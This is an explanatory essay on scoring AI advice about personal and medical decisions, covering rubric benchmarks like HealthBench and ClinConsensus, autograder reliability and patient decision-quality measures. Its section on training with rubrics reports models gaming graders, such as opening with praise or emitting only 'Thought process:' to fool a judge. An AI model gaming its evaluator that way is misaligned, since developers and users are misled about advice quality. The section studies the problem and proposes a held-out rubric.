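Most replies about a job offer or a bad knee recommend something that a sensible person could choose. An evaluator can distinguish them by scoring the reasoning behind each recommendation. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, that a rater uses to grade a response. The rater can be a person or a language model, which is then called an autograder. Whoever writes the criteria must first decide what good reasoning about a decision contains.

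### What a good process contains

Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis in the 1960s, held that a decision rests on what the person wants, can do and knows. According to *The Clarity Test*, from Strategic Decisions Group, a consultancy he co-founded, Howard wrote in 1968 that people should judge a decision by its process and the information available at the time, not by its outcome. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), he gave a clarity test for the questions in an analysis. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the move work out?" fails, but "Will he have more money left after tax and rent in two years?" passes.

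Howard's successors expanded his three elements to six. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) requires a suitable frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. The frame defines what the decision covers and what it leaves out. The alternatives must differ in ways that matter, and none may be there only to make another look good.

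*The Requirements for Decision Quality* groups alternatives, information and values as the "decision basis", which reasoning then combines. The knee tree has a branch for each of these and a combining step, but nothing for the frame, because the system takes the root question as given. The man with the job offer may ask whether to accept it when he is really wondering whether to leave his present job. Commitment to action fits advice less well, since he is the one who has to act. A reply can only make that easier, for example by telling him what to do before the offer expires.

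Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares the six requirements to links in a chain, with the decision no better than its weakest link. Spetzler and colleagues consider a link complete when more work on it wouldn't be worthwhile. Spending an afternoon looking up rents makes sense before moving to another city, but a rubric for a small purchase shouldn't require that much research. They developed the method as consultants, and their evidence for it is their experience with clients.

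The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann reached a similar list in *Decision Making* (1977) by describing how decisions go wrong. People consider too few options or goals, overlook the risks of the option they favour, search poorly for information, discount unwelcome evidence, never reconsider options they rejected early, and don't plan for carrying out the decision or for setbacks. In a delegated system, an evaluator could look for discounted evidence by checking whether a worker's discouraging finding affected the final advice.

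The overlap between these lists doesn't make them a definition. In *On the Assessment of Decision Quality*, Keren and de Bruin (2003) name career moves and marriage among people's common decisions and warn that it is often not obvious what a good decision is.

### Whether a better process leads to better results

If these lists describe good decision-making, people who follow them should do better on average. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested this on 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They looked for Janis and Mann's seven symptoms of defective decision-making in each crisis. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected US interests and international conflict. The more symptoms a crisis had, the worse its outcome tended to be on both measures.

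With 19 cases, a few doubtful ratings could change the result. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that newer evidence made the sources behind its rating look incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Hindsight could also bias the ratings, because raters know how a famous crisis ended and may look harder for faults in how it was handled if it ended badly.

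An easy crisis could also produce both a careful process and a good result. Schafer and Crichlow (2002) tested this possibility in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, using 31 cases from 1975 to 1993 and outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. They found that the situation had very little effect on the outcomes or on how well the group processed information, but that the group's structure and information processing were both significantly related to the outcomes. This strengthens the earlier finding, though neither study can establish that the process caused the results.

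The finding does not carry over directly to personal advice, because the experts could rate each crisis against American interests, and there is no such shared standard for a man who moves away from his friends. However, a delegated system can keep every sub-question and reply, which gives an evaluator a fuller record than historians have of a cabinet meeting. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) adds that the process also matters for a practical reason, because officials may have to defend a decision to the public, the press or their own staff.

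### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for the next reply, usually about 11. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and whether the reply follows instructions. Each carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. An autograder, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. If $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, then

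$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j z_j w_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}.$$

The denominator includes only the positive points. Suppose the criteria are worth +10, +5, +5 and −8, and a reply meets the first, second and last. It earns $10+5-8=7$ of 20 points, or 35%. Without the fault, it would have scored 75%. With the fault, it could still have scored 60% by meeting the third criterion, so good material can make up for harmful material.

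*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an emergency. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. A reply gets 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it doesn't direct the clinician to emergency help.

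The medical assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues built mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help. Its reply scored −3 out of 25 points, or −12%. Including the dose would have raised the score to 20%. If the rubric had given points for the call for help but deducted none for its absence, the reply with the dose would have scored 60% while still omitting the most urgent instruction.

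Evaluators must also choose how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method averages first and then limits only the overall score to the range from 0 to 1. A system that scored −12% on one conversation and 80% on another would average 40% by the first method and 34% by the second. An evaluator worried about dangerous replies should average first, so that a harmful reply lowers the average more than a useless one.

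### When one omission can be fatal

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, objected that averages reward replies for scattered correct points. Their test has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. A reply that meets fewer than ten gets nothing. If it meets $s$ criteria, its credit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,s-9)}{21}.$$

Nine criteria therefore earn 0%, ten earn 5%, twenty earn 52% and all thirty earn 100%.

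To set the threshold, the researchers had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.2 criteria on average, which the researchers rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have earned nothing. The threshold is therefore a doubtful minimum for acceptable advice, and the researchers say it is not a clinical safety limit.

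GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under the threshold rule. Most of this gap comes from the formula. A model that met exactly 52.1% of the criteria in every case would never fall below the threshold, yet it would score 31.6%. Zheng and colleagues see such gaps as evidence that many replies collect isolated points without reaching the threshold. Better evidence for their concern is that models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those about clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the particular case.

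Neither design is safe enough when a single omission could be fatal. Suppose the woman with the bad knee says it became hot and swollen overnight and she has a fever. The joint may be infected, and she needs urgent medical care. A reply that misses this but meets the other 29 criteria would score 95% in ClinConsensus. In HealthBench, the loss would depend on the criterion's weight and the number of other points available. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore the severity of errors, but leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

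A reply that misses this patient's possible infection should fail the whole test. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a similar rule in PhysicianBench, where a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. But with a long list of compulsory criteria, grading errors alone would fail many good replies, as they did with long claim trees. An evaluator should therefore reserve compulsory criteria for the few omissions that could be fatal, award points for everything else, and report how often a system fails any compulsory criterion.

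### Criteria for a particular patient

In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 17,688 criteria from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts in the upper throat behind the nose. Each of their 941 test cases stops at a point where doctors had to make a decision, and the model receives only the evidence available by then. This follows Howard's principle and prevents later results from influencing the criteria.

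The researchers score the decision separately from the model's use of evidence, its assessment of the patient's condition, its faithfulness to the record and its compliance with safety requirements. For the first three, a met criterion scores 1, a partly met one may score 0.5, an omission scores 0 and an error subtracts 0.5. An omission therefore lowers the score less than an error does, which is reasonable for most criteria but not in the case of the infected knee.

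Separate scores show differences that a single score would hide. When models had to decide which tests a patient needed, a small medical model called HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 93.1 out of 100 for using the evidence, close to GPT-5.1's 94.3. But it scored only 37.3 for the decision itself, while GPT-5.1 scored 96.7. A worker in the knee tree could also cite all the right facts about the patient and still draw the wrong conclusion.

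Averages also hide how often a model fails a safety criterion, because a model can meet most of the criteria in a case and still regularly fail one. Overall safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 across the 30 models, but in the cases about how far the cancer had spread, the median model failed at least one safety criterion 87.7% of the time.

Criteria this specific take a long time to write from scratch. The physicians behind ClinConsensus spent about 8 to 16 hours on each case, and others spent two to four hours reviewing it. Zhang and colleagues filled in templates with details from each patient's record. An evaluator could do the same for personal decisions, using a template such as "The reply uses the person's main stated worry to compare the options" and filling in the worry from the person's message.

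### Scoring the reasons apart from the recommendation

Medical criteria can draw on guidelines, but most personal dilemmas have none. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, has expert-written criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. The criteria check, for example, whether a reply identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other and gives advice the person can act on. A reply can score well whichever option it recommends.

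Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used everyday dilemmas from MoReBench in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* to study whether people care more about the advice or the reasons for it. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

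When people chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the adviser that shared only their values 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision and eight points more often than the one that shared both. For new tasks, their preferences shifted toward the adviser that shared both. When the task was to give advice, 12% wanted no adviser, compared with 38% when the task was to act for them.

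These preferences don't show which reply reasoned best. People may have liked hearing the case against their own inclination from an adviser that cared about the same things. Each reply also argued confidently from one value, so all three would have failed a rubric that required a fair account of both sides. The results do support scoring the reasons and the recommendation separately, because people treated them as different things.

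### A rubric for the job offer

To see how this works in practice, suppose the man with the job offer gives both salaries and both rents. He adds that his partner works in their current city, that he sees his friends most weekends and would hate to lose that, and that he has to answer by Friday.

Existing guidance for medical rubrics helps with wording the criteria. In *PanCanBench* (2026), each criterion is a complete sentence that a grader can mark yes or no, is worth at most ten points, and is tested on several AI replies. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes a rule that criteria for debatable claims should check the reasoning instead of a particular conclusion. The rubric below therefore gives no points for recommending either city.

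The short reply suggests that he ask the new employer whether he could work remotely half the week, and turn the job down if not. It explains that rent would take most of the extra pay and that he would lose his weekends with his friends. It says he should accept if he can find a flat at his present rent and most of his friends plan to leave anyway, and tells him to phone the employer tomorrow. The long reply asks why he wants to leave, suggests negotiating with his present employer, compares the salaries after tax and rent, and raises his partner's work. It lists his friends among the disadvantages, tells him to write his own list by Thursday, and concludes that the decision is personal.

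| Criterion | Requirement | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply asks or states why he is considering the job. | Frame | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The reply offers a realistic option besides simply accepting or refusing. | Alternatives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The reply compares the salaries after tax and rent. | Information | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The reply raises whether his partner could find work in the new city. | Information | 4 | 0 | 4 |
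| The reply uses his wish to stay near his friends to choose between the options. | Values | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The reply names a specific change that would reverse its advice. | Reasoning | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The reply gives him something to do before Friday. | Commitment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The reply makes an unsupported claim about the new employer. | Information | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **23 (77%)** | **19 (63%)** |

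The short reply has the higher total because it uses what he said, while the long one only repeats it. But the short reply leaves out his partner's work, which may be a serious omission, and the total hides this. Under the weakest-link rule, both replies would fail, the short one for its frame and the long one for its values and reasoning. The individual marks are more useful to the developer than either overall result because they show what to fix in each reply.

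### Whose values the points contain

The short reply's lead depends on how the points are assigned. If another author gave the partner's work eight points and the friends two, the total would still be 30, but the long reply would win 23 to 19. The short reply wins only if the points for friends and for a reversing change together exceed those for the frame and the partner, and the facts of the case can't determine whether they should.

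Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput argue in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that this problem affects every measure of quality in the field. They call such quality a formative construct, meaning that it consists of the criteria chosen to measure it. A decision's quality doesn't exist as a quantity until someone chooses the criteria and weights, whereas a patient's temperature is the same whichever thermometer the doctor uses. In their view, those choices reflect the preferences and interests of the people who make them.

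Some rubrics can still be better than others under this argument. A criterion that penalises invented facts is easier to defend than one that gives friends six points. Dowie and Kaltoft (2020), in *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, also accept that agreed measures are useful and necessary, provided people recognise that the measures depend on preferences and context. They compare decision quality with health-related quality of life, for which researchers have many measures.

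An evaluator can also let the man divide the points for values and trade-offs before he sees any replies. The evaluator would keep fixed weights for accuracy and safety, since the man's preferences don't make a false claim true. But he may give no points to his partner's prospects because he hasn't thought about them, and the reply that raises them would then get no credit for doing so, even though it helps him most. So the evaluator should also score the replies under several other reasonable sets of weights and report whether the ranking changes.

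### Long replies collect points

A reply that makes more points will usually meet more criteria. In ClinConsensus, physicians judged that the models' replies to 250 cases met just over half of the criteria, while the physicians' own answers to 285 cases had met 34%. The models may have given better advice, but the physicians may also have written less.

HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, has a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

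$$s_{\text{len}}=s-c(\ell-2000),$$

where $s$ is the original score as a fraction, $\ell$ is the length of the reply in characters, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. For HealthBench Professional, $c$ is $2.94\times10^{-5}$, so each extra 1,000 characters costs about three percentage points. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the report uses a larger value that costs almost eight points. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

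Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per reply and GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. Their corrected scores were 25 and 41. The formula implies uncorrected scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B would have ranked higher without the correction.

But the size of the penalty is also a judgment. With the other author's points, the long job reply is 13 percentage points ahead. Suppose it has 4,000 characters and the short one has 900. The smaller penalty takes nine points off that lead, so the long reply still wins. The larger penalty takes off 24, so the short one wins. A fixed penalty also lowers the scores of replies that have good reason to be long, such as an explanation of surgical complications to a frightened patient. A more direct check, which Zheng and colleagues include in their general list of criteria, is whether the reply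 avoids redundant or irrelevant material. Graders then have to decide what is irrelevant, but they do consider the content.

### How reliable autograders are

ClinConsensus compares autograders with physicians on a large scale. Two groups of physicians marked the same 82,500 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 score for "met", for example, combines the share of the first grader's "met" verdicts that the second grader also gave with the share of the second grader's "met" verdicts that the first also gave. A macro-F1 of 1 is perfect agreement, and random marking would give about 0.5 here.

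Agreement between the two groups of physicians averaged 0.77. GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 with one group and 0.74 with the other, so it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.84 and 0.81 after training on physicians' marks. Agreement between the physicians varied depending on which model's replies they were marking. It was often low when a reply was broadly plausible but only implied an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan.

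Graders can have similar agreement scores even when one is stricter than another. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This difference matters for the passing threshold, which the researchers set using physicians' marks before using GPT-5.1 as the main grader. At those rates, a reply that physicians credited with 14 criteria would get only about ten from GPT-5.1 and would barely pass. Rankings were less sensitive to the choice of grader, as four of the top five systems stayed the same when the researchers graded all the cases with the trained Qwen model instead.

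Before interpreting an autograder's absolute scores, an evaluator should therefore have people mark a sample of the replies that the autograder scored. For the job rubric, that sample should include borderline replies, such as one that mentions his weekends with friends just before its recommendation but doesn't say they influenced it.

### When a system learns the wording

Developers also use rubrics in training. The model writes several replies, an autograder scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can improve advice, for example by teaching the model to ask about a partner's work. But the model can also learn easier ways to satisfy the grader without improving its advice.

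Zenan Huang and colleagues report this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), for which they trained a model with a large collection of rubrics. The model learned to open by praising the user's question or to describe the qualities of its own answer, so the researchers added a rubric that penalised both habits. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the grader had a reference answer. The trained model stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the grader often marked as correct.

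Zhang and colleagues' 2026 cancer experiment offers related evidence, though it varied prompts instead of training. They asked models for the same decisions using a focused question, a broad request and a detailed prompt resembling a checklist, while keeping the patient, evidence and criteria constant. The broad request lowered decision quality in all 30 models. The checklist-like prompt raised decision quality, but the replies became less faithful to the patient's record and met fewer safety requirements. A model that has learned a rubric in training may apply a similar checklist in every conversation, and could likewise score higher on the listed items and lower elsewhere.

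The job rubric can be gamed in obvious ways. A system could collect the five points for reasoning by ending every reply with "If your rent doubled, I would advise the opposite", whether or not that was true. The evaluator could require that the change really would reverse the advice, but the grader would then have to work through the decision to check, and with further training the system might learn a way around the new wording too.

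A better safeguard is a second rubric, written by different people, that the developer never uses in training. If scores rise on the training rubric but not on the hidden one, the system has probably learned the training rubric's wording. If both rise, the advice may have improved, or both rubrics may reward the same superficial habit. To tell which, the evaluator can show people unlabeled replies from before and after training and ask them to identify anything in each reply that would help the man decide.

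## Measuring whether a choice was informed and matched the person's values

A reply can meet every criterion in a rubric and still leave the man with the job offer mistaken about the rent, or persuade him to make a move he doesn't want. An evaluator has to question him as well as grade the reply to detect these problems. Medical researchers have long questioned patients to test decision aids, which set out a patient's options and help her work out what matters to her.

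The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration, which sets quality criteria for these tools, defines decision quality as the match between the option chosen and "the features that matter most to the informed patient". Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, take this to require that the patient know the best available evidence and that her treatment fit what matters most to her (values concordance).

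Neither requirement is enough alone. Suppose the first woman with a bad knee wants surgery because she believes she will be hiking again in two weeks. The operation would match her wishes, but those wishes rest on a mistake. The second woman, who looks after her sick husband, might know every complication rate, and so pass a knowledge test, but still have the operation because her surgeon favours it.

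The medical definition is narrower than the six requirements from decision analysis, which also cover how a person framed the problem and reasoned about it. If a woman knew the facts and then tossed a coin, her choice would meet the medical definition as long as the coin picked the treatment that matched her values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) doesn't count a bad outcome against a decision, and neither do the decision analysts.

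### Choosing the facts and the goals

Sepucha and colleagues (2011) tested the Hip/Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument, a questionnaire that takes about five minutes. They drew up a list of candidate facts and goals from the clinical evidence and from focus groups with patients, then asked 88 patients and 51 clinical experts to rate the items. Survey specialists turned the key items into questions. Ten patients filled in the draft while an interviewer watched, and afterwards the patients explained how they had understood it.

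The patients' ratings matter because clinicians choose different goals. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Decision Quality* describes similar work on breast cancer surgery, in which 71% of clinicians but only 7% of patients picked keeping the breast as a top goal.

The 2011 version has eight knowledge questions. The researchers dropped a ninth, about the usefulness of scans, because only 43% of clinicians answered it correctly. Patients also rate the importance of seven goals from 0 to 10: relieving pain, not being limited in what they can do, and avoiding surgery, over-the-counter medicine, prescription medicine, a long recovery and costs.

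### The knowledge score

The knowledge score is the percentage of questions the patient answers correctly. A question with several parts still counts for one point, and "I am not sure" counts as wrong. In a survey of 382 American patients who had either had a hip or knee replaced or discussed it with a doctor and declined, the average was 61%. Doctors and nurses who treated such patients averaged 78%. When some of the patients took the test again four to six weeks later, their scores were similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

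The answer key needs regular revision. In 2011, the correct answer to how long most people take to return to their usual activities was three to nine months. *Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013) reproduces a later version in full, in which the answer is two to six months. A patient who answered eight months would be correct only under the 2011 key.

### Predicting surgery from a patient's goals

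To score values concordance, Sepucha and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event from several pieces of information. The event here was having surgery. Only two of the seven goals still helped to predict it once the model included the others, along with whether the problem was in the hip or the knee. If $L$ is the patient's rating for not being limited, $A$ is her rating for avoiding surgery, and $H$ is 1 for a hip and 0 for a knee, the probability $p$ of surgery follows from

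$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-4.25+0.5844\,L-0.2290\,A+0.9681\,H.$$

A patient counts as matched if $p$ is above 0.5 and she had surgery, or if $p$ is 0.5 or lower and she didn't. The concordance score is the percentage of patients who are matched.

Suppose the first woman gives 10 to not being limited, because she wants to walk in the mountains, and 3 to avoiding surgery. The right-hand side is $-4.25+5.844-0.687=0.907$, so $p$ is 0.71. Her choice counts as matched only if she has her knee replaced.

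The second woman also gives 10 to not being limited, since she has to lift her husband. She gives 6 to avoiding surgery and 10 to avoiding a long recovery. Her $p$ is 0.55, so she counts as mismatched if she declines the operation, even though declining was the better option by her own ratings in the earlier worked example. The formula has no term for recovery time, which is her main reason for declining. If she had given 7 instead of 6 to avoiding surgery, $p$ would have been 0.498 and declining would have counted as a match.

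An evaluator who added avoiding a long recovery to the formula for her sake would also be adding the least reliable answer in the questionnaire. Its intraclass correlation on retesting was 0.55, while the other goals scored 0.72 or higher.

The formula also gives strange results for some patients at the extremes. A knee patient who gives 7 or less to not being limited cannot reach a probability of 0.5, even if she gives 0 to avoiding surgery and 10 to relieving pain. A hip patient who gives 10 to not being limited is always above 0.5, even if he also gives 10 to avoiding surgery. In the survey, about 73% of the hip patients had had surgery, compared with 51% of the knee patients. Hip replacements may work better, but the formula would look the same if surgeons were more inclined to operate on hips.

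### How good a result is 73%?

By this method, 73% of the patients had a treatment that matched their goals. A rule that ignores goals and predicts surgery for everybody would have matched 61.5%, because 235 of the 382 patients had surgery. Predicting treatment from the patients' goals and the affected joint removed about three in ten of the mismatches that this rule leaves.

Mismatches were more common among patients who had not had surgery. Of these, 41% had goals that favoured surgery, though some of them may have had it later. Of the patients who had had surgery, 18% had goals that favoured not having it.

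Matched patients were happier with their decisions, as we would expect if the score measures something real. When Sepucha and colleagues asked patients whether they would make the same decision again, 68% of matched patients answered "definitely yes", compared with 52% of the others. Matched patients were also slightly more confident that the decision had been right for them (8.7 out of 10, compared with 8.0).

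There are two other possible explanations for that gap. One is that surgery pleased people whatever their goals. That would make the matched group look happier, because about 69% of them had had surgery, compared with about 41% of the unmatched patients. This probably explains only part of the difference. It would account for all 16 percentage points only if surgical patients were about 57 points more likely than non-surgical patients to answer "definitely yes".

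The timing is harder to dismiss, because patients rated their goals about a year after deciding, when they already knew how things had gone. Someone whose operation went well may now believe that avoiding surgery was never very important to her. She would then be counted as having made a choice that matched her goals, and she would also be content with it. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that patients might have rated their goals differently nearer the decision.

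### Why the method is circular

The formula's weights describe how patients' goals related to the treatments they received, and the method uses those weights to assess whether the treatments were right. If many patients received the wrong treatment, the weights reflect that error.

If a clinic's surgeons listen to complaints about limited movement but dismiss fear of surgery, a model fitted to that clinic's patients would give avoiding surgery a weight close to zero, so the frightened patients who had operations would count as matched. A clinic that steered 95 of every 100 patients into surgery would score even higher, at about 95%, because a model fitted to its records would predict surgery for almost everyone.

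An evaluator can reduce the problem by using weights estimated from other patients. If half of the second clinic's patients had goals that the 2011 formula associates with surgery, and the clinic steered patients without regard to their goals, its score would fall to about 50%. But the 2011 weights came from patients on the registries of three academic hospitals and people who answered newspaper advertisements, and nobody checked whether those patients had received the right treatments either.

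Which patients fall above the 0.5 cut-off depends partly on whom the researchers recruited. They selected patients to get at least 100 in each key group, including those with and without surgery. If they had recruited three times as many similar patients without surgery, the constant in the formula would have fallen by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The first woman's probability would then be 0.45 instead of 0.71, and her knee replacement would count as a mismatch even though her goals were the same.

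The formula agrees fairly well with what patients said they wanted. The average predicted probability was 0.74 for patients who had preferred surgery, 0.59 for those who had been unsure, and 0.40 for those who had preferred other treatment. This is useful evidence that the weights reflect patients' wishes as well as surgeons' habits, but it isn't fully independent, since these patients were also recalling their preference after the decision.

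For some decisions, patients' goals don't predict their treatment. Massachusetts General Hospital found that patients with coronary artery disease who felt strongly about not being cut open were just as likely to have bypass surgery as those who didn't. Either the questions didn't cover what mattered to these patients or their wishes had little influence, and the hospital planned further studies to find out which. If 90% of such patients had the operation, the regression method would still report that about 90% of treatments matched patients' goals. An evaluator should therefore publish the score for always predicting the most common treatment next to the concordance score, and check that each weight has a sensible sign.

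### Simpler ways to check the match

Sepucha and Fowler compare the regression with two simpler methods. In one, the simple match, the evaluator asks which treatment the patient wanted and checks whether she received it, but doesn't examine why she wanted it. Sepucha and Fowler recommend this method until researchers agree on something better, though they mention the criticism that it sets a fairly low bar.

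The dissonance score averages her ratings for the goals that count against the treatment she received, so a high score is bad. Suppose the goals that count against surgery are avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery. The second woman would then score 8 if she had the operation. If she declined, the goals that count against her choice might be relieving pain, not being limited and avoiding years of painkillers. Her ratings for these, 9, 10 and 4, would average 7.7. The two scores correctly reflect that she gives up a lot either way, but they are too close to help much in deciding which choice suits her. The score also gives every goal equal weight.

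Evaluators also have to decide how to classify patients who don't know what they want. Sepucha and Fowler count them as mismatched because they consider it part of clinicians' job to help patients reach a preference. *Leveraging the electronic health record*, a study of seriously ill patients' records, puts cases with unclear goals in a separate class, "uncertain concordance". A separate class seems fairer when the patient has good reason to be undecided.

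*Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) combines the simple match with a knowledge test. Its informed patient-centred score is 1 for patients who are well informed and receive the treatment they prefer, and 0 for everybody else. The table applies several rules to the 309 Danish patients in the trial who had an ordinary consultation. The second and third figures are calculated from percentages reported in the paper.

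| Scoring rule | Patients who pass |
|---|---|
| Received the preferred treatment, with "unsure" as a mismatch | 74% |
| The same, leaving out unsure patients | 85% |
| The same as the first rule, but only for patients who had surgery | 82% |
| Well informed, whatever the treatment | 58% |
| Well informed and received the preferred treatment | 44% |

A hospital could truthfully report either 85% or 44% for the same consultations. The 44% is almost exactly what one would expect if knowledge and matching were unrelated, since 58% of 74% is 43%. Well-informed patients were hardly more likely than the rest to get what they wanted, so an evaluator can't substitute one measure for the other.

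The third rule resembles the official American version in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2958*, which covers only people who have had a joint replaced. They pass if they score at least 60% for knowledge and clearly preferred surgery. Limiting the measure to surgical patients is practical because hospitals can easily find them, but it leaves out anyone who wanted surgery and didn't get it, which was about 5% of patients in the Danish group after six months.

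The pass mark for knowledge also matters. The short version of the test has five questions, so "at least 60%" means at least three correct answers. Pedersen and colleagues describe the pass mark as above 60%, which would mean at least four. With the answer choices that Sepucha and Fowler print, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 14% of the time if the pass mark were three and about 2% if it were four.

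A mismatch between a patient's stated preference and their treatment isn't always a mistake. In the Danish trial, patients stated their preference a week after the consultation, and the researchers checked their treatment six months later. About 7% of the ordinary-consultation group preferred to avoid surgery but later had it. Some may have given in to pressure, but others may have tried exercise for three months and sensibly changed their minds.

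Small choices in the scoring rule can matter even more when researchers infer preferences from attitudes. Perestelo‐Perez, Rivero‐Santana and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression*, asked patients about their attitudes to antidepressants and psychotherapy, then compared these with the treatment each would choose. Choices matched attitudes in 38.2% of cases when the cut-offs were at the middle of each scale, and in 31.3% when they were at the average scores. With the mid-scale cut-offs, none of the 12 patients who chose only medication had a matching choice. Both questions about antidepressants were about drawbacks, so a patient who worried about side effects but considered the drugs worthwhile looked as if she were acting against her own values.

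Some measures don't check whether the choice matched the person's values. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, in the form that Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues describe, counts patients who know the facts, feel clear about their values and can name a preferred treatment. A patient could pass while choosing the option that conflicts most with those values. Only 13 of the 86 decision-aid trials they reviewed reported any measure of agreement between values and choice, and six of those used this one.

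### Feeling certain and being informed

The most common measure in those trials was the Decisional Conflict Scale, which 47 of them used. It has 16 statements about whether the person feels informed, clear about her values, supported, certain, and satisfied that the decision is a good one. Two examples are "I understand the options" and "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me". She rates each statement from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The score is the average rating multiplied by 25, so it ranges from 0 (no conflict) to 100. Someone who agrees with every statement, but not strongly, scores 25.

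The scale is useful for finding people who are distressed or stuck, but it measures only how people feel. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) compared how informed people felt with what they knew, using a national survey of 2,575 Americans aged 40 and over who had recently made one of nine common medical decisions. About 36% rated how informed they felt as 10 out of 10. Overall, these people were no more likely than others to have high knowledge scores. The link appeared positive for surgery and negative for cancer screening, but both estimates were too uncertain to rely on. For all three types of decision (surgery, screening and medication), people who trusted their doctor were more likely to feel extremely well informed.

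A more recent European survey, *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, found a modest link between perceived and actual understanding among people with cancer. But about a quarter of those who answered both questions felt they had received enough information about their options and said their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. Combined treatment may not have been suitable for all of them, so some may have had all the information they needed.

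Learning more can also make people notice how much they don't know. In the depression trial, patients who had just used a decision aid answered 6.9 of 8 knowledge questions correctly, against 4.6 in the control group, but still averaged 55 out of 100 on the part of the scale that measures feeling uninformed. Their overall decisional conflict was lower than the control group's, but their choices were no more concordant.

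An exercise can also bring people's choices closer to their values without making them feel surer. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Some first compared pairs of made-up treatments, an exercise meant to reveal their priorities. Those who did the exercise chose the treatment that fit their top priority more often than those who did not, but they felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. The researchers added this measure of fit after collecting the data, so the finding needs to be replicated.

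For the second woman, a very low conflict score might be a bad sign. Her options are almost equal by her own ratings, so if she feels certain after reading an AI system's advice, the advice may have obscured how close the decision is. An evaluator who rewarded low conflict would encourage confident replies, whether or not she learned anything from them.

### Applying the measures to an AI system's advice

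The knee questionnaire is ready to use, and Massachusetts General Hospital's *Hip and Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2014) lists a review from 2024. But its designers assumed that a clinician had already found surgery to be a reasonable option for the patient. Someone who types "my knee hurts" to a chatbot may have a torn ligament or an infection. An evaluator has to check first whether the treatment is suitable, because informed agreement to an unsuitable treatment isn't a good decision.

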